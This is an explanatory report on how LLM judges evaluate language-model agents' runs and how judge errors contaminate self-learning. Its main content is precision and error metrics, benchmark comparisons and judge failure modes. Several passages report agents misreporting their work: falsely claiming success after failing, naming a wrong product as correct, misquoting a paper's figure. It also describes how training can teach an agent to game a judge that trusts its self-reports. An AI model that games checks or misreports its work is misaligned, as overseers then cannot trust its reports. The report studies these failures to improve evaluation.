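# How Evaluator Quality Limits What Language-Model Agents Learn from Their Own Runs

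## What does an evaluator do when an agent learns from its own runs?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions, for example to browse websites, operate phones or repair software. The model receives a task and a description of its surroundings, such as the text of a web page, and picks an action, such as a click. It then receives the result and picks the next action, repeating this until it marks the task as finished or runs out of steps.

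Language-model agents can also improve with practice. Each task an agent attempts leaves a record, and researchers have found several ways to use these records to improve the agent's behaviour without asking people to write correct solutions. All of these methods need an evaluator to distinguish the runs that worked from those that didn't. The evaluator can be a fixed rule, a test suite or a person. But rules take time to write for each new task, and people are slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model, which they call a judge. Judges make mistakes, and the agent then learns from their incorrect judgments as well as their correct ones.

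### One run, from start to finish

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to answer a customer's question on a shopping site, "What is the date when I made my first purchase on this site?" The agent replied with the latest date in a table headed "Recent Orders". The right answer was in the full order history, which the agent never opened.

The full record of such a run is called its trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) writes a web agent's trajectory as o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is what the browser showed at that step, each a is an action, and each r is the model's written reasoning for that action. In this example, the trajectory would include the agent's arrival at the table, its reason for stopping there, and the wrong date it gave as its reply.

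Learning from this record takes a loop of four steps. The agent acts, the evaluator labels the trajectory, some procedure turns the labelled trajectory into a signal, and the signal changes what the agent does later. The signal might be an instruction to try again, a written lesson or a training example. Nothing in the run itself marks the date as wrong, because the agent gave it as its final answer and a shop returns no error message when a visitor misreads a table. So if the evaluator accepts the run, every later step uses the wrong date as if it were right.

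### What the evaluator returns

The simplest output is one label for the whole run, success or failure. Ouyang and colleagues use a judge of this kind. Its prompt contains the user's request, the agent's action history, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply. The judge's instructions are to check whether the agent did enough, and to give some reasoning followed by a one-word status. For example, an agent that lists a shop's top search terms without first sorting them by number of searches has probably failed, even if the list looks plausible. A judge following the same advice on the purchase date would look for a step where the agent opened the full history and find none.

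Some evaluators can also return no verdict. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, built a checker for agents that operate computers, and it can return "abstain" when the evidence is inconclusive. They note that a failed run can look fine because edits remain unsaved, an operation fails without a visible warning, or the agent reports completion after doing half the job.

A single label for a whole run hides which steps were good, and a failed run can contain many good steps. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes an evaluator with two modes. In the whole-run mode, only the last step gets a score, 1 or 0. In the per-step mode, the evaluator classifies every action as completing the task, making progress, or contributing nothing. Actions that contribute nothing get a negative score. On the purchase-date task, a click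 that leads to the customer's orders would count as progress, but the reply would not.

An agent can act well and still fail its task. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores process and outcome separately. The evaluator lists criteria for the task, awards points for each, and divides the points earned by the points available to get a process score between 0 and 1. It also gives a yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full process credit but a failed outcome. If it lost points for the login wall, it would be learning from a penalty it couldn't have avoided.

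The most informative output is a written diagnosis, which carries far more information than a label. Rosset and colleagues' evaluator also produces a report that sorts failures into 7 categories with 24 subtypes and gives the step at which each one happened. In the purchase-date example, a useful diagnosis would be that the agent mistook a table of recent orders for the complete list. Pan and colleagues' evaluator also wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, but the researchers used only the verdict. A diagnosis can be wrong in more ways than a label, since it can be right that a run failed but wrong about why.

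### Where the verdict goes

The most immediate use of an evaluator is to decide whether the agent should retry the same task. Pan and colleagues did this with Reflexion, a technique that Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. The agent attempts the task, and the evaluator judges whether it succeeded. If the evaluator judges the attempt a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again, for up to three rounds in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, the agent stops. If the evaluator wrongly accepted the shopping agent's answer, the agent would stop with the wrong date instead of getting another chance to find the order history.

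A verdict can also shape an experience memory, a store of past runs or lessons that the agent consults on later tasks. In ReasoningBank, once the judge has labelled a run, a language model distils it into at most three short lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and some content. Depending on the label, the model is instructed to explain either why the run succeeded and what strategy would transfer, or why it failed and how to prevent the failure. When a new task arrives, the system finds the most similar past task and puts its lessons into the agent's prompt. In Ouyang and colleagues' example, one such lesson led the agent to check the full order history, where it found the correct date. If the judge had accepted the original bad run, the model would have been instructed to explain why reading the Recent Orders table worked, and the system would have stored that explanation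 as a lesson.

The remaining use is to update the model's weights. In filtered behaviour cloning, engineers keep the runs or steps that the evaluator accepts and train the model to imitate them. Pan and colleagues collected 737 runs from a phone-control agent on 80 iOS tasks, kept only the steps that the evaluator scored as progress or better, and fine-tuned the agent on them.

Reinforcement learning uses the rejected runs too. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular variant, the model attempts the same task several times and the evaluator scores each attempt. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, notes that this amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts, including false positives. Suppose the shopping agent makes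 four attempts and the evaluator accepts only one, which has the wrong date. Training then pushes the model towards that attempt and away from the other three, including any that were right.

These uses of the evaluator differ in how long a mistake lasts. A wrong verdict during a retry affects only one task. A mistake saved in memory lasts until someone removes the entry, and ReasoningBank adds entries without pruning old ones. A mistake trained into the model's weights has no entry to remove. The uses also draw on different runs. Retries follow only rejected runs, and filtered training on whole runs uses only accepted ones, while ReasoningBank and reinforcement learning use both.

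### Counting an evaluator's mistakes

Counting an evaluator's mistakes requires a reference label, the ground truth, which usually comes from an executable test or from people. The correct label isn't always clear. Rosset and colleagues mention a user who asks for a table through one booking site and gets it through another. They count this as a success unless the user insisted on the site, because they think the user mainly wanted the table. Another team could reasonably count it as a failure, which would change the evaluator's measured error rate even if the evaluator stayed the same.

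An evaluator makes a false positive when it accepts a run that failed according to the ground truth, and a false negative when it rejects one that succeeded. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that it accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of successful runs that it rejects. Papers often report recall, the share of successful runs that the evaluator accepts, which is 1 minus the false-negative rate.

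Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the ground truth. It is the figure people quote most readily, but it can be very misleading. If an agent succeeds on 10% of its tasks, an evaluator that rejects every run has an accuracy of 90%.

Two other measures reveal this problem. Youden's index, or J, is 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. Equivalently, it is the share of good runs accepted minus the share of bad runs accepted. A perfect evaluator has J = 1. The evaluator that rejects everything has J = 0, as does any other that accepts good and bad runs at the same rate. If J is below 0, the evaluator accepts bad runs at a higher rate than good ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) credits the index to a 1950 paper by Youden and makes it central to a theory of reinforcement learning with an imperfect evaluator.

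Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for chance agreement. Two labellers who each call a certain share of runs successful would agree on some runs even if they assigned their labels at random. Kappa is the observed agreement minus this chance agreement, divided by 1 minus the chance agreement. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the evaluator that rejects everything also scores 0 on kappa. Rosset and colleagues use kappa to compare their evaluator with human labellers.

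Precision is the share of accepted runs that really succeeded. Unlike the measures above, it directly measures how clean a set of accepted runs is. If a memory or training set treats every accepted run as a success, its contamination is 1 minus precision. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure because a false positive puts a failed run into the training data as an example to copy.

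Precision depends on the evaluator and also on the agent. Let p be the agent's success rate, t the share of successful runs that the evaluator accepts, and f the false-positive rate. Out of all runs, a share p·t are successes that the evaluator accepts, and a share (1 − p)·f are failures that it accepts. By Bayes' rule,

precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

An evaluator with t = 0.8 and f = 0.2 accepts 80% of good runs and 20% of bad ones. If an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, the evaluator accepts 24 good runs and 14 bad ones, so 24 of the 38 accepted runs are real successes. If the agent succeeds in only 10 of 100 runs on harder tasks, the same evaluator accepts 8 good runs and 18 bad ones, so 8 of the 26 accepted runs are real successes.

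| | Agent succeeds on 30% | Agent succeeds on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs accepted | 24 | 8 |
| Good runs rejected | 6 | 2 |
| Bad runs accepted | 14 | 18 |
| Bad runs rejected | 56 | 72 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| J | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Precision | 63% | 31% |

On the harder tasks, more than two thirds of the runs that the same evaluator passes as successes are failures, even though its accuracy and J are unchanged. This happens because there are more bad runs for it to misclassify as good. This is unfortunate, because hard tasks are where an agent has the most to learn.

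Something similar happens with real evaluators. Sun and colleagues tested the same judge, a model that looks at the recorded observations and gives its verdict in a single pass, on two benchmarks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, its accuracy was 73.4% and its precision was 68.2%. On ScienceBoard, which uses scientific software, its accuracy was almost the same, at 71.6%, but its precision was only 42.9%. Its false-positive rate was slightly lower on ScienceBoard (24.8% against 27.9%). It missed more of the good runs there (recall was 60.0% against 75.0%), but that explains little of the gap in precision. Most of the gap arises because the agent succeeded less often on ScienceBoard. These figures imply a success rate of roughly 44% on OSWorld and 24% on ScienceBoard. If the agent had succeeded as often on ScienceBoard as on OSWorld, the judge's ScienceBoard error rates would have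 given a precision of about 66%.

The formula also shows that reducing false positives is the best first step toward getting clean examples of success on hard tasks. In the example with a 10% success rate, an evaluator that caught every good run (t = 1) would have a precision of 36%. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.1 and leaving t unchanged would give a precision of 47%.

If the agent improves, p rises, and the same evaluator yields cleaner data as long as t and f stay constant. At a success rate of 80%, its precision would be 94%. A poor evaluator might therefore be good enough to get an agent started, after which the data would improve by itself. Whether t and f stay constant as the agent changes depends on what kind of mistakes the evaluator makes.

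### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one that is independent of the task and of the model's output once the truth is fixed, so its probability depends only on whether the run succeeded. Experimenters usually imitate such errors by flipping correct verdicts with a fixed probability. If the judge of the purchase-date task made only random errors, it would sometimes accept the latest date and sometimes reject the earliest one, both unpredictably. The agent could do nothing to cause or avoid these errors, so the two error rates would stay constant as its behaviour changed. Random errors also tend to average out over many runs, and as long as J is above 0, a good strategy is accepted more often than a bad one.

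A systematic error recurs whenever a task or run has a particular feature. Lù and colleagues give examples of evaluators rejecting successful runs and accepting failed ones. One rule-based checker wanted the answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected an agent that named the park in a full sentence. It would reject every agent that answers that way. On another task, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent stopped after putting it in the cart, but the judge reported a purchase. On the purchase-date task, a judge that sees only the final page might accept the Recent Orders answer every time, because nothing on that page shows that older orders exist. More runs would only repeat the wrong verdict, and a memory or training set would then contain the same wrong lesson many times. ReasoningBank's design gives some reason to worry about this, because the judge runs on the same language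 model as the agent. Whatever led the model to misread the table as an agent may also lead it to misread the table as a judge.

An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the agent can learn to produce. If a judge misreads dates on sites that put the day before the month, the error is systematic, but the agent can't exploit it because it doesn't control how a site prints dates. It can exploit a judge that accepts its own account of what it did. Lù and colleagues observed an agent that failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim and accepted the run. Such a judge would more often accept runs in which the agent writes "I have checked the complete order history", whether or not it had checked anything, and training would make the sentence more common. The false-positive rate would rise even though the judge had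 not changed. Gupta and Joshi note that the agent has to be able to produce whatever triggers the error often enough for training to reinforce it.

For this reason, an error rate measured before learning starts may be a poor guide to the error rate later on. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of an evaluator's errors matters more than how often they occur. Their evidence comes mostly from mathematics, with some from code. They found no training studies of evaluators for agents' long, many-step tasks, so it is uncertain how far the conclusion applies to web agents. Exploitation also doesn't strictly require a weight update. A memory that records why accepted runs worked could store the reassuring sentence as a strategy, which would then appear in the prompts for later runs.

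## How accurate are evaluators of agent runs?

Several teams have compared evaluators' verdicts with human labels for agents that use websites, phones and software tools. In 2025, about 30% of the runs that the best judges accepted as successful had failed. In studies from 2026, the better judges agreed with people on roughly 80% to 90% of runs, and one judge that was given the intended answers reached 97%. These numbers need careful interpretation because the agents in each study succeeded at different rates and people disagree about which runs succeeded.

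### Web agents in 2025

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four agents on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, whose settings ranged from shopping sites to company IT software. Six experts labelled the runs using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning.

The 12 judges follow three designs. AER, the evaluator by Pan and colleagues, gets the agent's thoughts and actions plus the last screen, either as an image or a caption. In NNetNav, one model summarises how the page changed at each step, and the judge rates the run from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counted as success. Lù and colleagues' own simplified judge gets the agent's steps and the last page, either as structured text or a screenshot.

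| Evaluator | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks' own rules | none | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| AER, caption | GPT-4o | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| AER, screenshot | GPT-4o | 67.6% | 71.5% |
| NNetNav | Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Simplified, page text | GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Simplified, page text | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Simplified, page text | Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7% | 79.0% |
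| Simplified, page text | Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| Simplified, page text | GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Simplified, screenshot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Simplified, screenshot | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Simplified, screenshot | Qwen2.5-VL | 64.5% | 86.1% |
| Simplified, screenshot | GPT-4o mini | 64.5% | 78.3% |

No judge reached 70% precision overall, and none was best on every benchmark. The GPT-4o judge that read the page as text had 94.6% precision on basic office tasks but 63.0% on harder tasks in the same software. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what current judges can do.

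The benchmarks' own rules have the highest precision by far, but they rejected 44% of the runs that the experts counted as successes. This distorts published results. On WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, the experts put the success rate of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent at 55.1%, and the rules put it at 30.8%. The rules also ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent there, when the experts had them the other way round. (The GPT-4o judge made the same mistake about the ranking, although it overestimated both agents.)

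The rules give a cleaner set of successes, but the GPT-4o judge is better overall at telling good runs from bad ones. The experts counted about 27% of all the runs as successes. At that rate, the judge's precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 14% and a J of about 0.70, compared with about 4% and 0.52 for the rules.

### Phones and software tools in 2026

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used 931 runs by four agents on 289 tasks across 68 Android apps. Two to four graduate students independently labelled each run. Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of the labels, and the students settled disagreements by discussion. They labelled 52.8% of the runs as successes.

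The team then paired each of six judge designs with each of five models, making 30 judges. Five designs came from earlier benchmarks, and the sixth was the team's own simple baseline. The table shows each judge's accuracy, with the designs ordered roughly by how much of the run the judge sees.

| What the judge sees | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
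| Last screen only (A3, final state) | 81.5% | 78.1% | 78.4% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Batches of screenshots, one sub-goal at a time (A3, essential states) | 80.0% | 81.9% | 81.3% | 78.1% | 83.7% |
| Last screen and a summary of the steps (from AgentRewardBench) | 84.9% | 86.1% | 87.2% | 82.8% | 89.3% |
| Text record of actions and screen contents (AndroidArena) | 84.6% | 83.9% | 79.0% | 88.2% | 87.7% |
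| All screenshots, with taps marked (SPA-Bench) | 80.1% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 90.6% | 89.8% |
| Actions and up to 48 screenshots (simple baseline) | 85.7% | 84.9% | 86.0% | 90.8% | 90.9% |

The most accurate judge, the simple baseline with Gemini 3 Flash, had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 96.3% on phone runs. Its precision was higher than the 69.8% of the best web judge in 2025, mostly because the phone agents succeeded more often. The judges' false-positive rates are similar, at about 15% for the phone judge and 14% for the web judge. If only 27% of the phone runs had been successes, a judge with the phone judge's error rates would have had a precision of about 70%. The phone judge does miss far fewer successful runs. The tasks also differ, so this comparison doesn't show whether newer models have become better at spotting failures.

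*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that receive images from a user and then call functions in simulated apps. Three annotators labelled the same 100 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The annotators had the same material as the judges, including a list of the changes each run made to the apps' database. A majority of them labelled 44 runs successful.

| Judge | Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Precision |
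|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 17.9% | 6.8% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 3.6% | 27.3% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 3.6% | 40.9% | 93% |

The top two judges are one point apart in accuracy, but Qwen accepted 10 of the 56 failed runs and Claude accepted 2. If the accepted runs were stored as examples of success, 20% of the examples would be failures with Qwen as the judge and 6% with Claude. Because the sample is small, Claude's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 12%.

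The best agreement comes from Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*. They gave phone agents vague requests, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the results. Over 100 runs, the judge agreed with a human annotator on 97.0% of task verdicts, with a kappa of 0.94. The judge had a lot of help, since for each task it received a checklist of about five criteria and the details that the user had in mind, such as the party size.

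Someone had to write and check those details for every task, and an agent learning from new tasks doesn't have them. The result still suggests that a recent model can check a run very reliably when it is told what counts as success.

### Why judges get runs wrong

Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of the five borrowed designs misjudged. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. In 12 of the 48 GPT-5-mini cases, the judges relied on the last screen and missed that the agent had completed the task earlier. In another 7, the agent had made a change that did not show in the screenshots.

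Judges also rely too much on the agent's own account of a run. Lù and colleagues describe a task that asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one. The judge, which had no screenshot, repeated this claim and accepted the run. When Lù and colleagues removed the last page from a GPT-4o mini judge's input, its precision fell only from 64.5% to 60.7%, so its verdicts must have rested mostly on the agent's steps and reasoning.

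Newer designs try to guard against this. Ma and colleagues tell their judge to trust tool results and the database but not the agent's claims. Rosset and colleagues score each criterion twice, once from the agent's text and actions alone and once with the screenshots, and then investigate any discrepancy. In one run, their evaluator caught an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper when the paper's abstract gave 2.8%.

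Long runs may also be harder to evaluate. Rosset and colleagues argue that a judge given too many screenshots in one prompt has trouble finding the few that matter, while a judge given only the last few may never see the decisive one. Their evaluator, the Universal Verifier, therefore rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines only the most relevant ones. This took 65 language-model calls for a run with 47 screenshots.

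There is less direct evidence that a run's length itself makes evaluators less accurate. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was less accurate when given up to 192 tiny screenshots (86.6%) than when given up to 16 larger ones (91.2%). But only 12 of their 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so accuracy more likely fell because the images had become too small to read. Their phone runs are too short to test how accurate evaluators are on long runs.

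In many other cases, the judge had the evidence but didn't check it properly. Of the 78 errors the Qwen judges shared, 27 involved a missed constraint, such as a request for the nearest car park, and 27 involved a task only partly done. Lù and colleagues saw an agent find a travel time but then report that the task was impossible instead of giving the user the time. The judge noted that the travel time was on the screen and accepted the run.

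A judge can also add requirements that the task doesn't contain. Rosset and colleagues had a model write scoring criteria for a task about finding a concert and some songs by its performers. An early version of the criteria required ticket information and web links, which nobody had asked for. The agent's run scored 5 out of 9 and failed under that version, but scored 5 out of 6 and passed once those criteria were removed.

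Finally, some requests have no settled answer, like the request for a table through a particular booking site. Wang and colleagues found 22 runs that both GPT-5-mini and Qwen judges consistently got wrong, and they suspect the runs themselves were ambiguous.

### Can a stronger model make up for missing evidence?

Some of these errors should disappear as models improve. Others shouldn't, and there is a simple argument for why.

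Suppose a user asks two agents to turn on a phone setting. One does it, the other forgets, and both finish on the home screen. A judge that sees only the last screen gets the same input in both cases, so it accepts each run with the same probability, a. On runs like these, its false-positive rate is a and its false-negative rate is 1 − a, so

J = 1 − a − (1 − a) = 0

This holds for any model. A stricter model has a lower a, which only swaps false positives for false negatives. More generally, if the judge can't distinguish a share u of the successful runs from an equal share of the failed runs, J can't exceed 1 − u.

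Rosset and colleagues came close to testing this by replacing the models in two older judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, with the newer GPT-5.2 while keeping the prompts and the choice of screenshots the same. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the final answer but not the list of actions. WebJudge receives the actions and at most five screenshots but not the final answer. The Universal Verifier can use the screenshots, the actions and the final answer.

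The runs came from a small web agent, Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and outside annotators labelled another 106.

| Judge and model | In-house: false positives | In-house: false negatives | In-house: J | Outside: false positives | Outside: false negatives | Outside: J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 | 28% | 18% | 0.54 |
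| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 | 40% | 12% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.36 | 26% | 29% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |

WebJudge's results largely fit the argument. With the newer model, it accepted fewer bad runs and rejected more good ones, and its J fell slightly on both sets. But the J of WebVoyager's judge almost doubled on the outside runs, which means that GPT-4o had been failing to use evidence it already had. Rosset and colleagues call the gains from the newer model modest and credit their own evaluator's advantage to its design. The in-house results support this view better than the outside results do.

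Their best evidence that design matters is that the Universal Verifier, using the old GPT-4o, reached a J of 0.52 on the in-house runs, higher than either older judge reached with GPT-5.2. Switching the verifier from GPT-4o to the stronger o3 raised its kappa from 0.53 to 0.72, but four newer models, up to GPT-5.4, brought no further improvement. The evidence available to the verifier may set that limit, but errors in the human labels would also produce a plateau.

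The design includes much more than a better choice of screenshots. One of the researchers built the evaluator over three weeks and 32 experiments, raising its kappa from near zero to about 0.7. The researchers attribute about half of the gain to better scoring criteria. They tuned the evaluator on the same 140 in-house runs they used to test it, so those scores are probably somewhat inflated. The scores were also fairly noisy, with repeated tests on identical prompts giving kappas between 0.64 and 0.71.

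They also asked an AI research agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, to write the prompts from scratch. The kappa for its prompts levelled off at about 0.55 after roughly a day. The agent mostly patched individual failures, whereas the human expert drew general rules from them, such as separating nitpicks from critical mistakes. When the agent started from the expert's finished prompts, it found some further improvements.

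The phone judges also show how accuracy changes when the model stays the same and its view of the run changes. With only the last screen, GPT-5-mini was the least accurate of the five models. With the actions and up to 48 screenshots, it was practically tied for the best, and its recall rose from 62% to 95%. It had been rejecting good runs because the last screen didn't give it enough proof of success. The prompts also differed, so the view may not explain the whole change. But Wang and colleagues also varied the screenshots within their baseline design. Going from 3 full-size screenshots to 16 smaller ones, at about the same cost, raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.1% to 91.2% and Qwen's from 83.8% to 86.5%.

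More evidence doesn't always make a judge more accurate. Ma and colleagues' judges had access to every change to the database, yet their verdicts differed from people's on 13% to 20% of runs. Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o mini judge had slightly lower precision with both the page text and the screenshot than with the screenshot alone. So the argument is right that the evidence limits a judge's accuracy, but many judges are still well below that limit, and a better model helps them. For a judge that is shown only the last screen, a better model may mainly produce more rejections, and the remedy is to show it more of the run or, as some recent evaluators do, to let it query the live application.

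### Which way do the errors lean?

Rules tend to reject good runs, as the web benchmarks showed, but not all rules do. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, uses scripts that check the state of the device instead of matching the wording of an answer. These scripts agreed with Wang and colleagues' annotators on 94.6% of runs, compared with 92.2% for their baseline judge with GPT-5-mini.

Judges from the GPT-4o generation tend to be too lenient. Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o judge overestimated nearly every agent's success rate. This leniency can inflate published scores. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the benchmark's own judge passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's runs, and the Universal Verifier passed 37.9%. The Universal Verifier is too strict, since it rejects nearly a third of good runs. If its error rates on the two labelled sets also apply here, the true success rate is around 50% to 55%, still far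 below 74.6%.

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic often lean towards rejection. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted only 2 of the 56 failed runs in the tool-calling study, but they rejected 41% and 27% of the successful ones, respectively. The Qwen models still lean towards acceptance. On AndroidWorld, the baseline judge had the same accuracy, 88.8%, with GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL, but its precision was 93.7% with GPT-5.2 and 80.2% with Qwen2.5-VL.

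Wang and colleagues describe GPT judges as conservative and Qwen judges as permissive. Of the errors that most designs shared, 30 of GPT-5-mini's 48 were false negatives, and 71 of Qwen's 78 were false positives. But this analysis left out their own baseline, in which GPT-5-mini wrongly accepted about 14% of failed runs and wrongly rejected 5% of successful ones. Whether a model is conservative or permissive therefore depends partly on its input, and a team that changes a judge's input should measure both error rates again.

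Leaning towards rejection keeps more failed runs out of the accepted set, but it isn't better for every purpose. Wang and colleagues also checked how well each of their 30 judges reproduced the human ranking of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. Success at this depended on a balance between precision and recall, and had no relationship with precision alone.

### Do judges favour their own model's runs?

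If a judge is lenient towards its own model family, a system like ReasoningBank, which uses one model as both agent and judge, would label too many of its failed runs as successes.

Ma and colleagues tested whether judges favour agents from their own model family by having three judges score the same runs by ten agents, with the Gemini judge as the point of comparison. The Claude judge scored Claude agents 3.9 percentage points lower than Gemini did and other agents 4.2 points lower, so it showed practically no favouritism. The Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than Gemini did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher.

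The Qwen judge accepts more failed runs in general, and most of the Qwen agents were weak, so it could have scored them higher without favouring them. But GLM 4.6V was about as weak as the second-smallest Qwen agent, and it got the same score from both judges. That makes real favouritism more likely, though one agent isn't much of a control. Most of the runs also have no human labels, so comparing the two judges can't show how much of the 6.8 points is error. All three judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order.

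Epoch AI found a similar problem in research tasks, where models preferred their own output to better human work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The models were choosing between two pieces of work, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether a run succeeded.

Besides the risk of favouritism, the agent and the judge may share blind spots. The Claude result doesn't rule this out, since a judge that misses the same errors as the agent can still be strict about everything else.

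### How far can people's labels be trusted?

All of these scores treat human labels as correct. Annotators agreed with each other on 89.3% of labels in Lù and colleagues' study (measured for only one agent on one benchmark), 88.4% in Wang and colleagues', and 89.3% in Ma and colleagues'. The outside annotators Rosset and colleagues hired agreed on 79.6%. Ning and colleagues had one annotator per run, so their 97% can't be compared with an agreement rate.

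A judge can score somewhat higher than these rates of agreement between annotators, though people often treat them as a ceiling. Suppose each annotator errs independently with probability e. Two annotators disagree when exactly one is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If they agree on 88.4% of runs, each is wrong about 6% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with a single annotator on 94% of runs. If they agree on 79.6%, each is wrong about 12% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with a single annotator on only 88%. Discussion or a majority vote among three people reduces the label error further.

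This calculation is too optimistic if annotators make the same mistakes, and there are signs that they do. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-examine 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's annotators had labelled as successes, and the expert thought 8 had failed. In one, the task was to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot.

The audit is small, so the true share of mislabelled successes could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 46%. One person did it, using Rosset and colleagues' own definition of success, and didn't check whether any runs labelled as failures had succeeded. But if 8 in 30 is about right, the effect on the 2025 scores is large. A perfect judge would reject the mislabelled runs and so appear to have a recall of only 73%. And if the GPT-4o judge accepted those runs as readily as the others, its true precision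 was about 51% rather than 70%.

The outside annotators first labelled each run without help, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. They changed 34 judgments, 31 of them from success to failure in line with the verifier. Some of these were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed a run that was supposed to find the cheapest used Porsche meeting certain conditions, then noticed a cheaper one in the results.

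But some annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and nobody tested this by deliberately showing them wrong verdicts. The verifier scores much better against the revised labels, with a false-negative rate of 35% and a kappa of 0.63. Against the original blind labels, the same verdicts have a false-negative rate of 62% and a kappa of 0.39, well below the 0.57 between the annotators themselves. Rosset and colleagues' claim that their evaluator agrees with people as well as people agree with each other therefore holds only for the revised labels. The outside results in the earlier comparison with WebVoyager and WebJudge also rest on the revised labels.

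In both cases, most of the suspected mistakes are failed runs that annotators had labeled as successes. These errors make a lenient judge look more accurate than it is, because it gets credit for accepting the same failed runs. They make a strict judge look less accurate than it is, because each failure it catches that the annotators missed counts as a false negative.

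## How reliable is a diagnosis of where a run went wrong?

A verdict covers only whether a run failed, while a diagnosis has to find the step where it went wrong, name the cause and suggest what the agent should do differently. On long runs, the best methods in one large 2026 comparison picked the same step as the human reference only about 30% of the time. Two trained annotators chose the same step in about 40% of cases, so people find this hard too. Advice from a model can still make an agent much better, but it is unclear how much this depends on the diagnosis being right.

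### What counts as the decisive error?

Researchers usually look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Testing a step means replacing its action with a correct one and letting the run continue to see whether it succeeds.

In the purchase-date task, correcting the final reply would have worked, because the agent could have opened the full order history instead. Going straight to the full history a few steps earlier would also have worked, even if the agent had done nothing wrong by then. Without a further rule about what counts as a mistake, the blame will tend to fall too early in the run.

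The definition can also pick out no step at all. Suppose an agent books a flight and a hotel, and independently gets the dates of both wrong. Correcting only one booking still leaves the trip wrong, so neither step is decisive.

Agents also behave partly at random, so a correction changes the chance of success but doesn't determine the result. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) therefore estimates the agent's chance of success at successive points in a run. In one software-repair run, the estimate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at step 6, when a file search that didn't look like an error led the agent to the wrong class. In the four runs that the researchers read closely, the decisive step was usually when the agent adopted a wrong explanation of the bug. Older judges tended to pick the next action instead, such as the bad fix or the failing test, which was only a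 symptom.

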